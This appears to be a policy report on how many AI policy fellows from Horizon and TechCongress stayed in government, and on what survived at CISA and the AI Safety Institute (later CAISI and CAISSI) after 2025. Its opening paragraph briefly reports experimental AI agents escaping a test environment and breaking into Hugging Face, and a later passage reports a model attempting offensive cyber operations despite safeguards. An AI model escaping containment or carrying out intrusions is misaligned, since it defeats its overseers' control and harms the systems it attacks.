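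In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student publication, extended the charge to the whole effective altruist movement, arguing that it had used three events of that summer and autumn to win support for slowing AI development. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other two events were an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research, and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic.

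Much of the article consists of checkable facts. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the incident. Several of the investigators had earlier worked for groups that the same donors support. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon eighteen minutes before his own announcement. The open letter's support from two nonprofits was also public. The Review inferred from such facts that the campaign was premeditated, but the evidence for that is much weaker. Newspapers often time interviews to planned announcements, so the eighteen-minute gap suggests that Coxon prepared his departure but is no evidence of who else was involved.

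The Review also noted that two House members who introduced AI bills on July 23, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had accepted donations from Anthropic. Federal law bars companies from donating directly to candidates' campaigns, so the money would have come from employees or a political action committee. The article does not name Horizon or any fellow, and it does not claim that anyone paid from outside the government worked on either bill. Its evidence is about donors, advocates and researchers who never held a post in Congress.

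## How many fellows stayed in government

Critics in 2023 worried about what fellows might do in a year or two inside an office. If the office then hires a fellow, that person can shape its work for much longer. Payroll records, press releases and official biographies are enough to identify most of those who stayed. The retention rates that the programs advertise are a poor substitute because they include many jobs outside government.

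### How to trace a cohort

Researchers tracing fellows' careers should start with the names the program published when the class began, because alumni lists compiled later tend to feature people with impressive government titles. Open Philanthropy announced all fifteen of its 2022 fellows together and gave each one's host, subject, earlier career and track (Congress, executive branch or think tank). Researchers should also record each fellow's second-year placement, since fellows could move between think tanks and government offices.

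Congressional jobs are the easiest to follow because the House publishes its spending, including salaries, every quarter and the Senate does so twice a year. Fellows whose whole salary comes from outside don't appear in these records, so a fellow's first payroll entry shows when they became paid congressional staff, and the last shows when they left. For agencies, researchers have to rely mostly on press releases and official biographies, which record arrivals better than departures. Self-written profiles on networking sites fill some gaps but may be out of date.

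The share of fellows who stayed in government depends on the date and the denominator, so both need to be fixed before counting. "Stayed in government" could mean that an office hired the fellow when the term ended, that the fellow held a government job two years later, or that the fellow holds one today. The denominator could be the whole class or only the fellows hosted by government offices. Fellows the researcher cannot find should stay in the denominator as unknowns, because dropping them assumes that they stayed in government at the same rate as the others.

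### The class of 2022

Government offices hosted five of the fifteen fellows, and three of those five worked on AI. Lisa Einstein's career is the best documented. She joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, as a fellow in the summer of 2022, and became executive director of its cybersecurity advisory committee the same year. She became CISA's senior adviser for AI in 2023 and its first chief AI officer in 2024.

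Lisa Einstein has since left CISA. *Lisa Einstein*, a biography from the Washington defense think tank CNAS, and the French-American Foundation's biography of the same title both describe her CISA post in the past tense and her work advising research at a Stanford laboratory as current. She counts as a success if the measure is whether the agency hired its fellow or whether she was in government two years after she started, but not if it is whether she is still at the agency. None of these measures covers what happened to the post itself.

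The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon AI fellow full-time by October 2023. Only one member of the 2022 class worked for the committee, on the staff of its space and science subcommittee. That fellow was almost certainly the one hired, because a fellow from the next class would have been only a few months into the placement.

Senator Heinrich's office still had a Horizon fellow that October, more than a year after its first one arrived. The first fellow may have renewed for a second year, or a new one may have replaced him, and neither would be a conversion. The remaining two fellows worked on biosecurity, one in the Defense Department's policy office and one at the Department of Health and Human Services. All three belong in the "unknown" column until someone checks the Senate payroll and asks the two departments.

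Two fellows are documented as having converted to government jobs. They make up 13 percent of the class, 40 percent of the five fellows whom government offices hosted, and 67 percent of those who worked on AI in government. All of these figures are minimums. If the three hosted fellows whose outcomes are unknown also converted, the rate among the five would be 100 percent. Some of the ten think tank fellows may also have entered government later, which would raise the rate for the whole class. Anywhere from none to four of the five hosted fellows could be in government now, assuming Einstein has not taken another government job.

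A retention count also leaves out what fellows did during their terms. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow had helped run the health department's program for free masks and home COVID tests, in a new office that might otherwise have had trouble finding staff. That work would be just as valuable if the fellow had left government the next day, but it would not be the kind of lasting influence this report is about.

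According to the biographies in the 2022 announcement, at least five of the fifteen fellows had already worked in or for a federal agency. The Senate Commerce fellow had been a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department fellow had held a position at the State Department, and the health department fellow had been a government contractor on threat-reduction programs. One think tank fellow had done an earlier fellowship at the National Science Foundation, and another had been a fellow on a Census Bureau project. People with that background might well have found government jobs on their own, so a government job after the fellowship is weak evidence that the fellowship changed anyone's career.

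### The class of 2023

The 2023 class is harder to trace because press accounts mix it with the 2022 class. Politico's October 2023 article named nine government hosts of current or former Horizon fellows. Three of them, Heinrich's office, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Department of Homeland Security, each had an AI fellow from the 2022 class. A fourth, the Defense Department, had a 2022 biosecurity fellow, who may or may not be the person Politico meant.

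That leaves five hosts with no match in the 2022 roster: the offices of Senators Rounds, Young and Blumenthal, the State Department and the House Science Committee. Most of the fellows at these hosts probably belonged to the 2023 class, although a 2022 think tank fellow could have moved to one of them for a second year. Five new government placements would equal the 2022 total. Counting who stayed would require Horizon's own list of the class and a check of the payrolls for each fellow after the summer of 2024, when a one-year term would have ended, and again after the summer of 2025.

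The Washington Examiner described two Horizon fellows who received offers to continue in government. One had worked at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other, a data scientist, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The article does not give their cohorts, and an offer does not show that a fellow stayed. The offers are still evidence that fellows could stay on in both Congress and the executive branch, at offices that work directly on AI chips.

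TechCongress fellows are easier to trace because they all go to Congress, so there are no think tank placements to exclude. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) lists nine fellows with their hosts and subjects. Four served with senators and five with committees, and four of the nine descriptions mention AI as part of the fellow's work. Retention in Congress for that class is therefore counted out of nine, or out of four for the fellows who worked on AI. Payroll records alone would show when any of them took a congressional job.

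TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) announced that five fellows from that year were moving into full-time congressional jobs. Three of them were joining offices that had hosted a fellow from the June 2023 class: Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Lummis's 2023 fellow worked on financial technology, while her 2025 hire is a policy adviser whose subjects include AI, export controls and permits for data centers. An office that hosts a fellow and two years later pays for a technical adviser has moved beyond accepting free help, but it may have wanted such an adviser all along and taken the fellow for that reason.

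### What the advertised rates count

Horizon has published two retention rates, both in its July 2025 call for applicants, which the job site Rise reposted as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Horizon said that 100 percent of its alumni had gone on to full-time policy and public service positions "or to graduate programs," and elsewhere that more than 90 percent had moved into full-time roles in policy and government. Both figures can be right if the remaining alumni, somewhat under a tenth, went to graduate school. Horizon's examples for the 100 percent figure included the Pardee RAND Graduate School alongside CISA and the Government Accountability Office.

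By July 2026, Horizon had dropped the 100 percent claim. Its call for the 2027 class, as Binghamton University reposted it, kept only the "over 90%" figure. Over the same year, the number of fellows and alumni that Horizon advertised grew from more than 85 to more than 100.

The 90 percent figure is easy to misread as a rate of government employment, because Horizon uses "policy roles" broadly. In the 2025 call, Horizon said it placed fellows in "full-time policy roles" and gave two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and CSET, as examples. If every member of the 2022 class had stayed at the original host in a permanent job, Horizon could have reported that 100 percent of the class was in policy and government, even though only 33 percent would have been in government and 20 percent in government working on AI.

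Some of the government jobs are also temporary. Horizon's examples include the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created for a limited period. "Transitioned" also describes only the move at the end of the fellowship, so it includes someone who took a government job and left after six months.

TechCongress states on its *About Us* page that over two-thirds of its fellows "stay in the public sector." Travis Moore told Roll Call in 2026 that two-thirds had shifted into public service and nonprofit organizations. In a post about a 2025 conference, TechCongress wrote that two-thirds of its alumni had gone to work in "the public sector and social impact spaces." The fraction is nearly the same in all three, but the last two categories are broader, so at most one of these descriptions is likely to be accurate. The broader wordings are safer to rely on, because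 the program is more likely to have shortened "public service and nonprofits" to "public sector" than the reverse.

The early fellow who had worked for the Speaker of the House went on to shape AI policy at the Commerce Department, then spent 2025 helping to start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that aims to make government more effective. She has counted toward the two-thirds throughout, but a count of government jobs would have dropped her when she left Commerce.

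TechCongress also counts the fellows who became full-time congressional staff, a clearer category than "public sector." By December 2025, 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27 percent, had done so. Two-thirds of 130 is about 87, so about 52 others went to agencies, state or local governments, or nonprofits. The share that entered government of any kind must therefore lie between 27 and 67 percent. The 35 seems to be a running total of everyone who ever made the move. TechCongress describes them as "serving as staffers," but it reached the number by adding five new hires to an earlier total of 30 without subtracting anyone who had left.

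That 27 percent, the share of fellows TechCongress has persuaded Congress to hire, is the best published measure of what the program originally set out to do. In an evaluation of its first classes, TechCongress listed among its aims proving the value of technical knowledge so that Congress "will hire for the expertise and bring it in-house."

Sarah Schacht's study of older technology fellowships found a lower figure over a longer period. Using data she had collected at Georgetown University's Beeck Center, she looked at fellows of Code for America, the Presidential Innovation Fellows and Fuse Corps from the 2010s. According to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, 76 of 438 fellows, or 17 percent, were still working in government two jobs after the fellowship. Among the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the rate was 20 percent.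 About a fifth of all the fellows became vendors to the government within two years.

Schacht relied on self-reported data, LinkedIn and public résumés, and found that a "surprising number" of former fellows had no trace online within a year. If she counted them as having left, the true share who stayed may be higher. One of several reasons she suggested for leaving is that fellows who want to stay start looking for a job too late. They need to start six to eight months before the term ends, which is four to six months into a twelve-month Horizon term.

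| Published rate | What counts as success | Government jobs only |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 2025: 100% | Policy, public service or graduate study | No figure from Horizon. For the 2022 class, at least 2 of 15 |
| Horizon, 2025 and 2026: over 90% | Full-time roles in policy and government | As above |
| TechCongress: two-thirds | Public service and nonprofits | Between 27% and 67%, with 27% in Congress |
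| Schacht's three programs: 17% | Government work two jobs later | 17% |

### What fellows would have done anyway

These rates don't measure how many fellows would have entered government without a fellowship. This matters especially for Horizon, because Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it has to choose people who will accept government pay over the long term. Choosing such people would produce a high retention rate even if the fellowship itself added nothing.

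The best evidence comes from *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), a study from the People Lab at Harvard Kennedy School. It compared fellows with finalists for the same programs who did not become fellows. The sample was 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts across four programs. The Presidential Management Fellows program brought people with advanced degrees into the federal government, Foster America works on child welfare, the Public Rights Project places lawyers, and Govern For America places recent graduates. Job and education histories came from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles, and covered the ten years before each person applied and up to nine years after.

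The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in two groups, here the fellows and the finalists. In an invented example, the share of fellows in government rises from 30 percent before the program to 80 percent after it, while the share of finalists rises from 30 to 50 percent. The estimated effect is the fellows' 50-point gain minus the finalists' 20-point gain, or 30 points. Subtracting each group's starting level removes fixed differences between the groups, and subtracting the finalists' gain removes changes common to both, such as those caused by a good year for government hiring. The estimate is right only if the fellows, without the program, would have followed the same trend as the finalists.

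Linos and colleagues found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap shrank over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the program began. The People Lab's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists these fellowships as lasting 18 to 24 months, so the effect lasted at least six years beyond them. The researchers found no evidence that fellows were more likely than finalists to be employed overall, or more or less likely to be in graduate school. Sciepura, Wall and Linos (2025) published the full article under the same title in *Public Administration Review* that July.

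Of the finalists who did not become fellows, 57 percent also worked in government at some point in the years that followed. This figure cannot be added to the 30-point gap to get the share of fellows who did so, because it counts anyone who held a government job at any time in the period, while the gap is for a single year. Together, the two results suggest that the fellowships brought in some people who would not otherwise have come and kept others in government for longer, but the published summary does not separate these effects. Compared with fellows, finalists were 12 points more likely to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting and law, and 6 points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector.

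Finalists are a much better comparison group than the general population, because they also wanted the job enough to get through the process, but some differences remain. In some of the programs, finalists were people who never found a placement. If agencies turned down the candidates they were least likely to hire in any case, part of the 30 points reflects the agencies' judgment of the candidates rather than the effect of the fellowship. The method would also miss fellows who had already decided to change careers, since that decision would not show up in their earlier jobs.

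### Whether the result applies to AI fellows

There are good reasons to think an AI fellowship has a similar effect. In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Linos attributed the success of these programs to simpler access, the support of a cohort and the prestige of being chosen. Applicants submit one application instead of applying to dozens of jobs, then get help finding a place. Horizon offers all of this. However, Linos and her co-authors did not test these explanations, and they acknowledge that their data cannot show why the programs work.

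All four programs, however, placed people in federal, state or local agencies, whereas most of Horizon's first class went to think tanks. A year at a think tank may lead to a job at another one. Congressional offices can hire a fellow without the long process that puts people off agency jobs, but a House member's office may already be at its staff limit. The effect for congressional fellows could therefore be larger or smaller than 30 points.

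AI specialists also have better-paid alternatives than most child welfare workers or recent graduates. A fellow with a strong technical record could have earned several times Horizon's 2023 salary at an AI company. Schacht's results suggest that this pay gap matters. If only 17 percent of technology fellows were in government two jobs later, those programs could have raised the rate at that point by at most about 17 points, even if no one in a comparable group without a fellowship had worked there. Horizon selects people willing to accept government pay, which should reduce the number who leave for better-paid jobs. But the finalists it rejects have presumably passed much of the same screening, so they would also be more likely to enter government on their own.

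The Harvard data come mostly from years when federal agency jobs were stable. The People Lab wrote in its 2025 report that cuts over the previous six months had created "unprecedented challenges" at all levels of government. The Trump administration has also closed the Presidential Management Fellows program, one of the four in the study. A fellow who moved into an agency job in 2024 could have lost it for reasons unrelated to the fellowship or the fellow's commitment.

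Horizon could run the same comparison on its own applicants, since it interviews and tests candidates before choosing a class and so has a record of who came close. The main limit is sample size. By a standard calculation, Horizon would need about 40 fellows and 40 finalists for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in government employment from 50 to 80 percent, and about 170 of each for a rise from 50 to 65 percent. It now has more than 100 fellows and alumni, so it could detect an effect as large as the one at Harvard but would probably miss an effect half that size. The five fellows whom government offices hosted in 2022 are far too few to detect either.

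## What survived in federal agencies after January 2025

Fellows who had moved into agency jobs by 2024 came under a new president when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. He revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI the same day and began cutting the federal workforce within weeks.

After a change of administration, a fellow, their post and their work can each continue without the others. If an agency leaves a post empty, for example, other staff may still do the work, or the work may stop until a later order revives it.

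### What began with the October 2023 order

Biden's order started a recruitment drive that the White House called the AI talent surge. The order also set up an AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which opened a single website for applicants and published its progress report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, in April 2024. FEDmanager reported in *“Unprecedented” Interest in Federal AI Jobs* that, by the task force's count, agencies had hired more than 150 people into AI and "AI-enabling" roles by the end of March 2024. Another 94 were due to start by the summer.

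Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people in fiscal year 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024). By August 2024 the total had passed 200, which CDO Magazine's *White House Achieves 200 AI Hires in Push for 500 by 2025* (2024) described as nearly halfway to the goal. But the 500 came on top of the first 150 hires, so agencies were less than a third of the way to the full total of more than 650.

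Many of these jobs were temporary from the start. Government Executive (2024) reported that two government-run programs would bring in 114 technologists in 2024, about three-quarters of them to work on AI. One, the U.S. Digital Corps, offers two-year fellowships that lead to a permanent federal job. The other, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, takes senior people from companies for one year. Anyone who started a one-year term in 2024 was due to leave in 2025 under any president, so a count of departures that year overstates how many the new administration caused.

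The surge also produced tools for hiring. OPM, the government's personnel office, issued guidance on how agencies should classify AI jobs and assess candidates, and set up a working group where recruiters and hiring managers compared methods (OPM 2024). Guidance like this can remain useful after its writers leave, but only if agencies are allowed to hire.

The order also led to a requirement that agencies name chief AI officers to promote the use of AI and manage its risks. Days after Biden signed it, the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

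The first Horizon class started more than a year before the institute existed, so what happened to the institute is weak evidence about those fellows' influence. It is better evidence of whether the government still wanted people with their skills.

### The dismissals of 2025

Trump's revocation removed the task force's legal basis, and after that no one was responsible for counting how many surge hires stayed. The revocation did not abolish the AI Safety Institute (Fortune, 2025), which was in greater danger from the staff cuts.

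Those cuts fell first on probationary employees. Probation usually lasts one or two years, during which an agency can dismiss new employees with far less procedure than it needs later. An AI specialist who started in the summer of 2024 was still on probation in February 2025, while a colleague who started in late 2023 with a one-year probation was not. Because so many of the surge's hires were recent, it would suffer whether or not the administration singled out AI staff.

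In February 2025 NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its staff. According to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025), they included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff who ran semiconductor subsidies. Axios concluded that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute, whose director had left earlier that month. But the institute was still operating in June, and the 497 were planned cuts across NIST, not a count of AI staff who lost their jobs.

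A former senior Commerce official who had worked with the institute told Axios (2025) that the administration's dislike of the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that the government would later see less of what the most powerful models could do.

Technologists also left other parts of the government. The White House turned the U.S. Digital Service, which repaired government software, into the home of Elon Musk's cost-cutting operation. In February, 21 of the service's staff resigned together. Days later, the General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house software team.

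Fellows on loan to agencies from outside organizations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) had no federal job to lose, but an agency could end an assignment early. No central record shows how many assignments agencies ended or refused in 2025 and 2026. The law still allowed these assignments, and in 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants more money for federal AI testing, recommended them as a temporary way to add staff. This recommendation does not show that agencies were using them as often as before.

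### Chief AI officers and the post at CISA

Chief AI officers remained in federal agencies after the order that had led to their creation was revoked. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in memo M-25-21 to keep or appoint one. The memo put more emphasis on spreading the use of AI than the Biden administration's guidance had, but it kept some safeguards for high-impact uses. Federal use of AI has since grown, although Brookings cautions that agencies report their own figures and that some offices are unsure what to include.

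The Pentagon kept its post of chief digital and AI officer when the person in it left. Cameron Stanley took over in January 2026, when Douglas Matty moved to a missile defense program. The office, which predates Biden's order and runs large data systems, has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon told contractors that the new name would not affect existing programs, according to ExecutiveGov.

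Lisa Einstein, the 2022 fellow who became CISA's first chief AI officer, held a post with none of these advantages. CISA protects civilian federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure protect theirs. The agency created the post to expand and govern its own use of AI and to see that infrastructure owners adopted AI safely, according to Stanford FSI's *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*. She had already led work on CISA's AI Roadmap, which also covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI, according to a Stanford biography.

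Her public profile also shows how easily a search can miss a fellow. GovCon Wire, citing her LinkedIn page, described her as a former staff fellow of the Federation of American Scientists and did not mention Open Philanthropy. The federation may have been her formal employer during the fellowship. Researchers who search for agency fellows only by the name of the program that chose them will probably undercount them.

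Einstein resigned in February 2025, six months after her appointment. Although she had been at CISA since 2022, she was still a probationary employee, probably because the new post had restarted her trial period. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025), she left voluntarily as the agency changed, and had declined the administration's deferred resignation offer. CISA had been hiring about five more people for her AI team until the layoffs and a hiring freeze stopped the process.

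Those five planned jobs are the best sign that the fellowship had led to something larger than one career. CISA had begun with a free fellow and was about to pay for a small team. Nextgov/FCW named no successor, and when it asked about the AI office, a spokesperson said only that "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" were working on the issue. That answer suggests CISA had spread the work among other staff, at least for the time being. The post was so new that it had never changed hands, and it had no established team to argue for a replacement.

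IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, left in the first months of Trump's term, and that an internal memo recorded the departure of virtually all its senior officials. The former Commerce official's prediction came true for CISA. According to the Institute for Progress, the agency still had no access to Claude Mythos, a model able to carry out cyberattacks, weeks after Anthropic released it in the spring of 2026.

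Agencies were assigned AI work again before their staffing recovered. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on advanced AI that gave instructions to the heads of the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) to two White House officials. By November, CISA had waived its usual hiring limits and added more than 200 people, and it expected to add over 400 more.

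The new hires may replace most of the headcount CISA lost without replacing what the departed staff knew. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to find out which capabilities the agency had lost (DiMolfetta 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*).

### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's statement, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security." The center became the government's main contact for AI companies that want their models tested.

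It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The center's official duties mix old and new. They include voluntary agreements with AI developers and unclassified tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The center must also assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, including the spread of American AI and competition with China. Testing American models for dangerous abilities was not a separate area,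 though it could fall under "secure deployment."

The center has little money for this list. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress puts the center's 2026 budget at about $15 million and estimates that a minimal version would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, about enough for the minimal version. In January, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a House hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources," FedScoop reported.

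NIST's page on the center gives no staff numbers, but the budget sets a rough limit on how many people it can employ. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee, including overhead, at about $350,000 a year. If the center spent nothing on computing or contractors, $15 million would pay for about 43 people at that rate, and $10 million would pay for 28. Guest researchers and staff on loan would add to the total without appearing in the budget.

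No public record shows how many of those people started in 2023 or 2024. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, mentions departures but does not give a number. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the institute's published staff names from 2024 with later biographies and agency directories.

The center's leadership has turned over. Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director in April 2026, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned three months later (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), and the head of NIST has since run the center as acting director.

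The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running the center. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that in about April 2026 Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. The administration also planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. If the center has thirty or forty people, losing three senior officials would be serious, even though they would still work for the government.

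By November, former officials were describing a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, with staff informally reporting to a White House office. Critics feared that the office might soften unwelcome findings, while others thought the connection could bring the center more influence and money. The arrangement was unstable, since Cairncross lost his job the same month, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* shows.

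### What the center tests and who sees the results

The second Trump administration inherited CAISI's testing of AI companies' models and extended it to three more companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed formal agreements in 2024, although CyberScoop traced the testing of their models to informal work early in Trump's second term. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

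Testing also continued after the center lost its director. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in late July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat (Khanna, 2026).

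But the public now learns much less. The AI Safety Institute published accounts of its tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Khanna complained about the same thing in August. In late November the newest assessment on the center's page was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. The lack of newer assessments is consistent with the reports, which members of both parties thought credible enough to pursue.

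How much the tests matter inside government is less clear. CyberScoop wrote in July that the White House had made the center one of its main ways of judging frontier models. Yet when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center's evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall had received a briefing on the technical findings, and his office had apparently tested the model days earlier. This is only one decision, but it is the kind for which the government would most want technical advice.

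### New recruits and Horizon's claim

The Trump administration has begun hiring technologists again. By November 2026, OPM's new US Tech Force had recruited nearly 500 engineers from private companies, about as many as agencies under Biden had planned to hire for AI in a single year. Their job was to secure government systems, not to advise on AI policy or test frontier models.

The obstacles to hiring are still much the same. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, blamed slow hiring procedures and uncompetitive pay, and recommended using OPM's powers to raise technical salaries. The 2024 guidance had evidently not solved these problems. The institute also blamed diversity requirements, which the Biden administration had not considered an obstacle.

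Outside fellows can in principle work at the center too. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and work with nonprofits. The last two routes would suit people paid by other organizations. Horizon says that participants in its newer programs have gone to CAISI and to the White House science office, which Kratsios leads. That is plausible, since Kratsios used to sit on Horizon's board. But NIST's page on the center does not list its staff, so outsiders cannot check the claim there. If true, it shows that Horizon could still place people in agencies under a second president. It would not show that any fellow from 2022 or 2023 had a lasting effect, because new fellows can arrive even if no earlier ones stayed.

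### Two readings of what agencies kept

On the more favorable reading, the agencies lost many of their people from 2023 and 2024 but kept their function. The best evidence is the center's testing. Two sources familiar with the center told Transformer that it continued its testing and research "as it has always done," and the number of participating companies grew from two to five. An office that depended on its original staff could hardly have done this while repeatedly changing leaders.

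The center has had three names and has kept testing under all of them, so the opposing view, that the government kept the labels and changed the function, is wrong about the center if taken literally. It describes other changes better. Chief AI officers kept their title while the emphasis of their work moved toward adoption. The center's findings once reached researchers, journalists and Congress as well as the companies, and now they appear to go mostly to officials. Test results that outsiders cannot read may still prevent a dangerous release, but they cannot inform public debate or let other experts catch mistakes.

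CISA seems to have lost the person, the team and perhaps the post, and it had to rebuild when the danger it had planned for arrived, so it fits neither reading well. Its AI Roadmap may still have helped the remaining staff. Evidence of that would have to come from what they did in the spring of 2026, which the Government Accountability Office could examine if it takes up the House Democrats' request.

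## What would remain if the outside funding stopped

Outside programs train and place more AI specialists in Washington in 2026 than they did in 2023. This growth does not show that the 2023 placements lasted, because donors have paid for new classes every year since, and a program can grow even if none of its fellows stay in government after their terms. A better test is to estimate how many former fellows would still hold government jobs a few years after the donations stopped.

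### Growth after the 2023 surge

Horizon has more than doubled the size of its classes since it began. In a January job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), it reported that more than 80 fellows had taken full-time placements since 2022 and that 35 more would follow during the year. Excluding the first class of fifteen, about 65 fellows took placements from 2023 to 2025, or roughly 22 a year. Horizon said the biggest obstacle to further growth was a shortage of its own staff, so it was evidently not short of money.

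Horizon has also added programs for people who are not fellows. The Career Accelerator, which began in 2025, offers part-time remote training, mentoring and help with job applications. Its first two cohorts had more than 60 participants, and Horizon planned to take 100 to 150 or more a year. The 2026–27 round lasts nine months and offers grants of up to $100,000 per person, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator*. Most participants get far less. Horizon committed about $400,000 to the first two cohorts, an average of less than $7,000 per participant. The grants can support people in unpaid or underpaid policy jobs, so some participants' jobs may depend on Horizon's money.

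In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with relevant experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000, and $250,000 or more for senior fellows.

The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that trains congressional staff, runs an eight-week, part-time course for conservatives who work on policy. The foundation's *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026) reported a third round with 20 fellows. The course is now called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, and a round is planned for winter 2027. The update also reported a first cohort of almost 40 people from Congress, the executive branch, think tanks and industry in the AI Policy Leadership Network, which the foundation runs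 with Horizon and the think tank CNAS. The foundation took the cohort to San Francisco to meet leaders in AI development.

TechCongress lists fifteen fellows for 2026 in *Where They're Serving*, five each with senators, House members and House committees. Nine of the fifteen descriptions mention AI, compared with four of nine in the June 2023 class. Smaller programs have also joined the field, including GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, in which participants do a research project under expert guidance.

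These programs would leave different things behind if donors stopped paying, because only some of them pay salaries.

| Program | Latest size | Who pays participants' salaries |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | 35 in 2026 | Horizon |
| TechCongress | 15 in 2026 | TechCongress |
| Horizon's Career Accelerator | 100 to 150 or more a year planned | Varies, with some grants from Horizon |
| Foundation for American Innovation's course | 20 in summer 2026 | Mostly their own employers |
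| AI Policy Leadership Network | Almost 40 in 2026 | Their own employers |

The foundation's course mostly trains people who already have jobs. The page for its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*, as the course was then called, lists 38 fellows and alumni, 15 of them in congressional offices or committees. Two of the 15 have the title of fellow and one is an intern, but the others appear to hold ordinary staff jobs. If the foundation ran out of money, those staff would keep their jobs and what they had learned. But the course is not the reason they work in Congress.

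A Horizon fellow's position is less secure. Horizon could keep operating for a while, because its reserves at the end of 2024 covered nearly four years of spending. But the reserves would run out sooner at its present scale. At the 2027 rates, 35 standard fellows cost about $5.1 million a year in salaries and benefit stipends, nearly as much as Horizon's total spending in 2024.

Former fellows at think tanks might also lose their jobs if the donors withdrew from AI policy altogether, and not only from Horizon. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all the money for CSET, for example. Horizon counts "over 90 percent" of its alumni in policy and government jobs, but some of those jobs are at organizations that would lose funding too. Only the former fellows on a government payroll would avoid this risk.

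### How quickly the staff would disappear

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long converted fellows would last:

Staff this year = r × staff last year + c × fellows finishing this year

Here r is the share of former fellows in government who stay from one year to the next, and c is the share of finishing fellows who move into government jobs. No program has published r, and the published figures for c are incomplete, so the numbers below are illustrative.

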